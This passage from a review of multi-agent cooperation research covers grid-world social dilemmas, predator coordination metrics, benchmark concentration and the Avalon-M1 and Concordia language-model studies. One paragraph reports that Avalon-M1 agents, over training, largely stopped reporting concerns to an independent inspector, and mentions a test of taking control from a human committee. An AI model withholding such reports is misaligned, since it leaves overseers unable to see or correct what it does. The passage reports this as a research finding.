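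If soup is the only goal, whether the cooks helped each other may not matter until the kitchen changes. A pair that has never passed anything across a counter has not shown that it can. The same training method produced hand-offs in the kitchen that required them, so the lack of hand-offs in the first kitchen probably reflects the layout more than any limit of the models.

The Clean Up agents divided the work without any role labels. When all seven shared one set of trainable weights, the team averaged 0.1 apples, because every agent tended to do the same job. But Mao and Perrault checked the roles in only one training run. The three eaters in that run collected about 175 apples in total, far above the reported average of 93, so the run may have been unusually good. Since all the agents learned from the team's total, the cleaners lost no reward by cleaning.

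In Commons Harvest, the score understated the change in behaviour. Before training, agents using the menu had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, but after training about 2.5 patches survived to step 400. The harvest rose 28 per cent, from 77 apples to 98, though Mao and Perrault describe it as nearly flat. The number of surviving patches isn't a better measure by itself, since agents that refuse to eat also leave apples on the trees, as some altruistic agents did in SocialJax.

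### Hunting side by side

Measures of behaviour can mislead too. In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the number of wolves present at a capture. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) show why this count may not be enough. They trained two predators and two prey on 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 grids, where one predator could catch a prey alone.

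One experiment compared independent learners with a central learner. Each independent predator keeps a table of values for its own five actions. The central learner keeps one table for the pair, with a value for each of the 25 combinations of their actions, and learns from the pair's total reward. Sharing a table and a reward might help the predators coordinate.

To measure coordination, the researchers asked whether a pair caught more than its members' separate skills could explain:

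gain from hunting together = C(A, B) − C(A, random) − C(B, random) + C(random, random)

C is the number of captures per step, and "random" is a partner that moves at random. Suppose two random predators catch 2 prey in 1,000 steps, A and a random partner catch 5, and B and a random partner catch 4. If A and B hunt independently, they should catch 7 (5 + 4 − 2). Catching 8 would be a gain of 1 capture per 1,000 steps. To count as coordinated, a team also had to catch prey together, or trap prey between its predators, more often than random predators did.

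On the small grid, trained predators were together at captures more often than predators acting at random in 20 of 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina. But they were less likely than the random predators to have the prey between them in 21 of the 24, and the pair gained from hunting together in only two. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern. On the larger grid, Atif and colleagues found no coordination.

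Central learning did not make the predators more coordinated. It helped in one case, on the small grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, when both predators carried out the best combination of actions in their shared table. This cut the steps they needed for their captures by 42 per cent, from 40.8 to 23.7. On the larger grid, the same rule made predators slower in every setting, because they had rarely tried the combination listed as best and so were mostly trying something new.

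The larger grid also revealed that the comparison was flawed because the two methods broke ties between equally valued actions differently. Independent learners took the first action in the list, a common programming default that here meant moving right, while the central learner chose at random. With equal speeds and limited stamina, games between centrally trained teams lasted 6.4 steps longer than games between independent ones. Once both methods broke ties at random, the centrally trained teams' games were 10.9 steps shorter.

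This happened even though the agents had trained for 200,000 episodes and could beat random opponents. In more than half of the situations they met, they had never tried the action they rated highest. Values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked best and often tied. Atif and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who store values in tables test trained agents against random ones, measure how many situations and actions the agents have tried, and use the same tie-breaking rule for every method.

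Their task never required teamwork, so it can't show whether central learning helps when one predator is not enough, as in Tan's joint task. Exact ties are also rare in neural networks. The problem of untried combinations is more likely to carry over, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents.

### Dependence on a few environments

Most of the evidence in research on teams that share a reward has long come from a few test environments. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. Two environments dominated: the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a squad of learning agents fights a squad run by a script, and the Multi-Agent Particle Environments, in which simple figures move through continuous space. Amo (2023), in *Environment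 Design for Cooperative AI*, cites the survey for the finding that over 60 per cent of the 2021 papers used only one of two environments.

That figure is dated, but the pattern lasted beyond 2021. In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found that research still concentrated on the same two environments and made little use of Level-Based Foraging. Papers such as *QSIM* (2026) still test on the StarCraft challenge, though a few examples can't show how common this is today.

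The choice of maps within one environment can change how algorithms compare. The original StarCraft study tested algorithms on 14 maps and found QMIX better than VDN, the value decomposition method that SocialJax also tested. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the same data using only six of the maps, two from each level of difficulty, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster. There are 3,003 ways to pick six maps out of 14, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the results has a lot of freedom.

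Popular tests also become less useful over time. By 2021, the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most of the common maps in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. The challenge's designers later found that agents could succeed by memorising what to do at each time step, and released a second version with randomised battles.

These surveys left out social dilemmas, where agents have individual rewards. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, argue that such mixed-motive settings have been tested less systematically than purely cooperative or competitive ones. Studies of social dilemmas also favour a few environments, especially Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In SocialJax, partly shared reward does better than fully shared reward in Clean Up but worse in Gift Refinement, so testing in only one of them would be misleading.

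Familiar environments are still useful because researchers can compare new results with old ones and change one thing at a time. Gorsane and colleagues accept using them for small, precise steps in designing algorithms, provided that the environment's designers fix the set of tasks in advance. They also recommend ten independent training runs, more than most of the grid-world studies here used. But their protocol scales returns relative to the worst and best algorithms tested, so it can hide a failure common to all of them, much as Melting Pot's scale did when its exploiters failed.

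Some findings still held after the code and rules changed. One example is the benefit of partly shared reward in Clean Up, though that finding concerns only a single game.

### Whether people behave the same way

*Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compares how groups of people and trained agents play Clean Up, to study how a concern for reputation affects when and where players clean. The agents had an added motive to keep a good reputation, which could guide them only when players could tell one another apart.

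The model predicted the human pattern well. Concern for reputation led groups to take turns cleaning instead of each player keeping to its own territory. Comparing these patterns is a closer test than comparing total scores, because two groups can collect the same number of apples while dividing the work differently.

But the researchers gave the agents this motive, which agents rewarded only for the apples they collect themselves lack. The experiment therefore supports a particular account of reputation in people, but does not show that reinforcement learning produces human-like cooperation by default.

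People have also played a forerunner of Commons Harvest. In these 2010 experiments, which supplied the regrowth rule for Commons Harvest, Janssen and colleagues let participants pay to fine one another. Participants did so, but the fines did not increase the group's harvest, even before subtracting their cost, unless people could also talk. In the orchard that Perolat and colleagues studied, tagging prevented depletion without any communication. The results are compatible because a tag, unlike a fine, physically keeps a harvester away from the apples. Talking also helped GovSim's language models, which overfished more when the researchers stopped their conversations.

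People come with language, habits of fairness and experience of other shared resources, whereas most trained agents start from random actions, so a grid world is not a substitute for a human community. A match between agents' behavior and people's is most informative when a model predicts in advance how people will respond to a change in the rules, as with reputation in Clean Up.

### Agents that hire copies of themselves

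Similar problems may also appear when agents write software or do research. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to run small organisations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, giving each a job title and description. The copies share files and a message board. All of them learn from the organisation's total reward, as under common reward in a grid world, with no estimate of who contributed what. A time limit gives them a reason to work in parallel.

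On software-building tasks, "lead" roles rose from about 1 to 11 per cent of hires over 200 training steps. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent over the same period. At first, most opening plans for building software from scratch split the program into parts for different agents to write. By the end, about half gave the main program to one agent while others tested and reviewed it.

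The chief executive assigns each copy its job, but training shaped which jobs it assigns. The number of hires is poor evidence of a learned preference for teamwork, because the researchers penalised organisations that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed. The change in the kinds of jobs it assigned is better evidence, since no rule required it.

The agents in Avalon-M1 are copies of one language model with identical weights. Identical weights prevented specialisation in Mao and Perrault's Clean Up study, but in Avalon-M1, giving each copy a written job description and its own working history seems to be enough to make the copies behave differently. The model's size may also contribute, since it is about thirty times larger than the largest model in the Clean Up study.

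Zarov and colleagues also checked whether organisations did better because their members worked together. In one test, they let a single agent use as much output for thinking as an eight-hire organisation used. In another, they ran eight agents that never communicated and had another copy choose the best answer.

| Test | One agent | Organisation | One agent, more thinking | Eight separate agents |
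|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Computer terminal tasks | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the proofs, a single agent with more time to think did just as well. Where organisations beat the ordinary single agent, giving that agent more time to think achieved about four-fifths of the gain overall. The clearest benefit of organising was speed. Over 12 tests, organisations reached similar average scores to the long-thinking agent in about a third of the calculated time. As with the cooks and the predators, comparing a team only with an ordinary single agent would have exaggerated the benefit of teamwork.

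### What collective reward did not teach

Avalon-M1's training contained no conflict between an agent's reward and the group's, so its success at work is weak evidence of how it behaves in social dilemmas. Zarov and colleagues tested those separately, at several points in training. In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed about half of their money at step 50, 81 per cent at step 100, 31 per cent at step 150 and about half again at the end. When they could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent.

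Each of the eight players in their Stag Hunt could take a hare worth a guaranteed 4 points or join a stag hunt that needed six players. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent during training. The agents' written reasoning did not become more selfish, but they mentioned more often that the hare was the safe choice. In the terms used for grid worlds, the obstacle was fear, and training on collective reward had not removed it.

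The model also became less likely to involve people outside the group. In one test, agents could take control away from a human committee, but none did. At step 50, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector. From step 100, this happened in at most 7 per cent of runs. This may be because training had never rewarded such reports, but the researchers did not isolate the cause. A score that counts only the group's success would not show this change, just as the Melting Pot contest's ranking did not show harm to the bots.

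These tests are still artificial, and they follow one model through one training run. Without a matching model trained on individual reward, they cannot show that collective reward caused the changes. But they are a reason not to assume that agents that work well as a team will cooperate when the payoffs change.

### Negotiating with strangers

Deployed agents will often meet partners they did not train with. The Concordia contest applied Melting Pot's approach to language models, using stories instead of maps. In one of its five settings, two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and decide what each will contribute. In another, workers decide whether to strike, knowing that a strike helps everyone if enough join but costs each striker a day's wages.

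*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports an average score of 0.43 for the 25 teams' agents, on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible. Because the scale uses theoretical limits, a failed exploiter can't set the maximum. Only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" agent the organisers supplied for comparison.

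Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to require. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. This supports the idea that the contest tested social skills. In Melting Pot's contest, by contrast, the leading entries did especially well in scenarios that did not require such skills.

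The stories have the same incentives as a grid-world dilemma, but agents don't have to walk, aim or search. An agent can't fail because it never found the river, though it can still fail in other ways, such as losing track of its goal during a long conversation. A language model also acts as game master and decides what happens after each action, so the rules are less exact than in a grid world.

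The scores are a poor guide to current agents. Every team in the 2024 contest had to use Gemma 2, a small model that was modest even then, and could change only the program around it. Several participants also said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the 14 hidden ones, perhaps because they had tuned the agents to the public ones.
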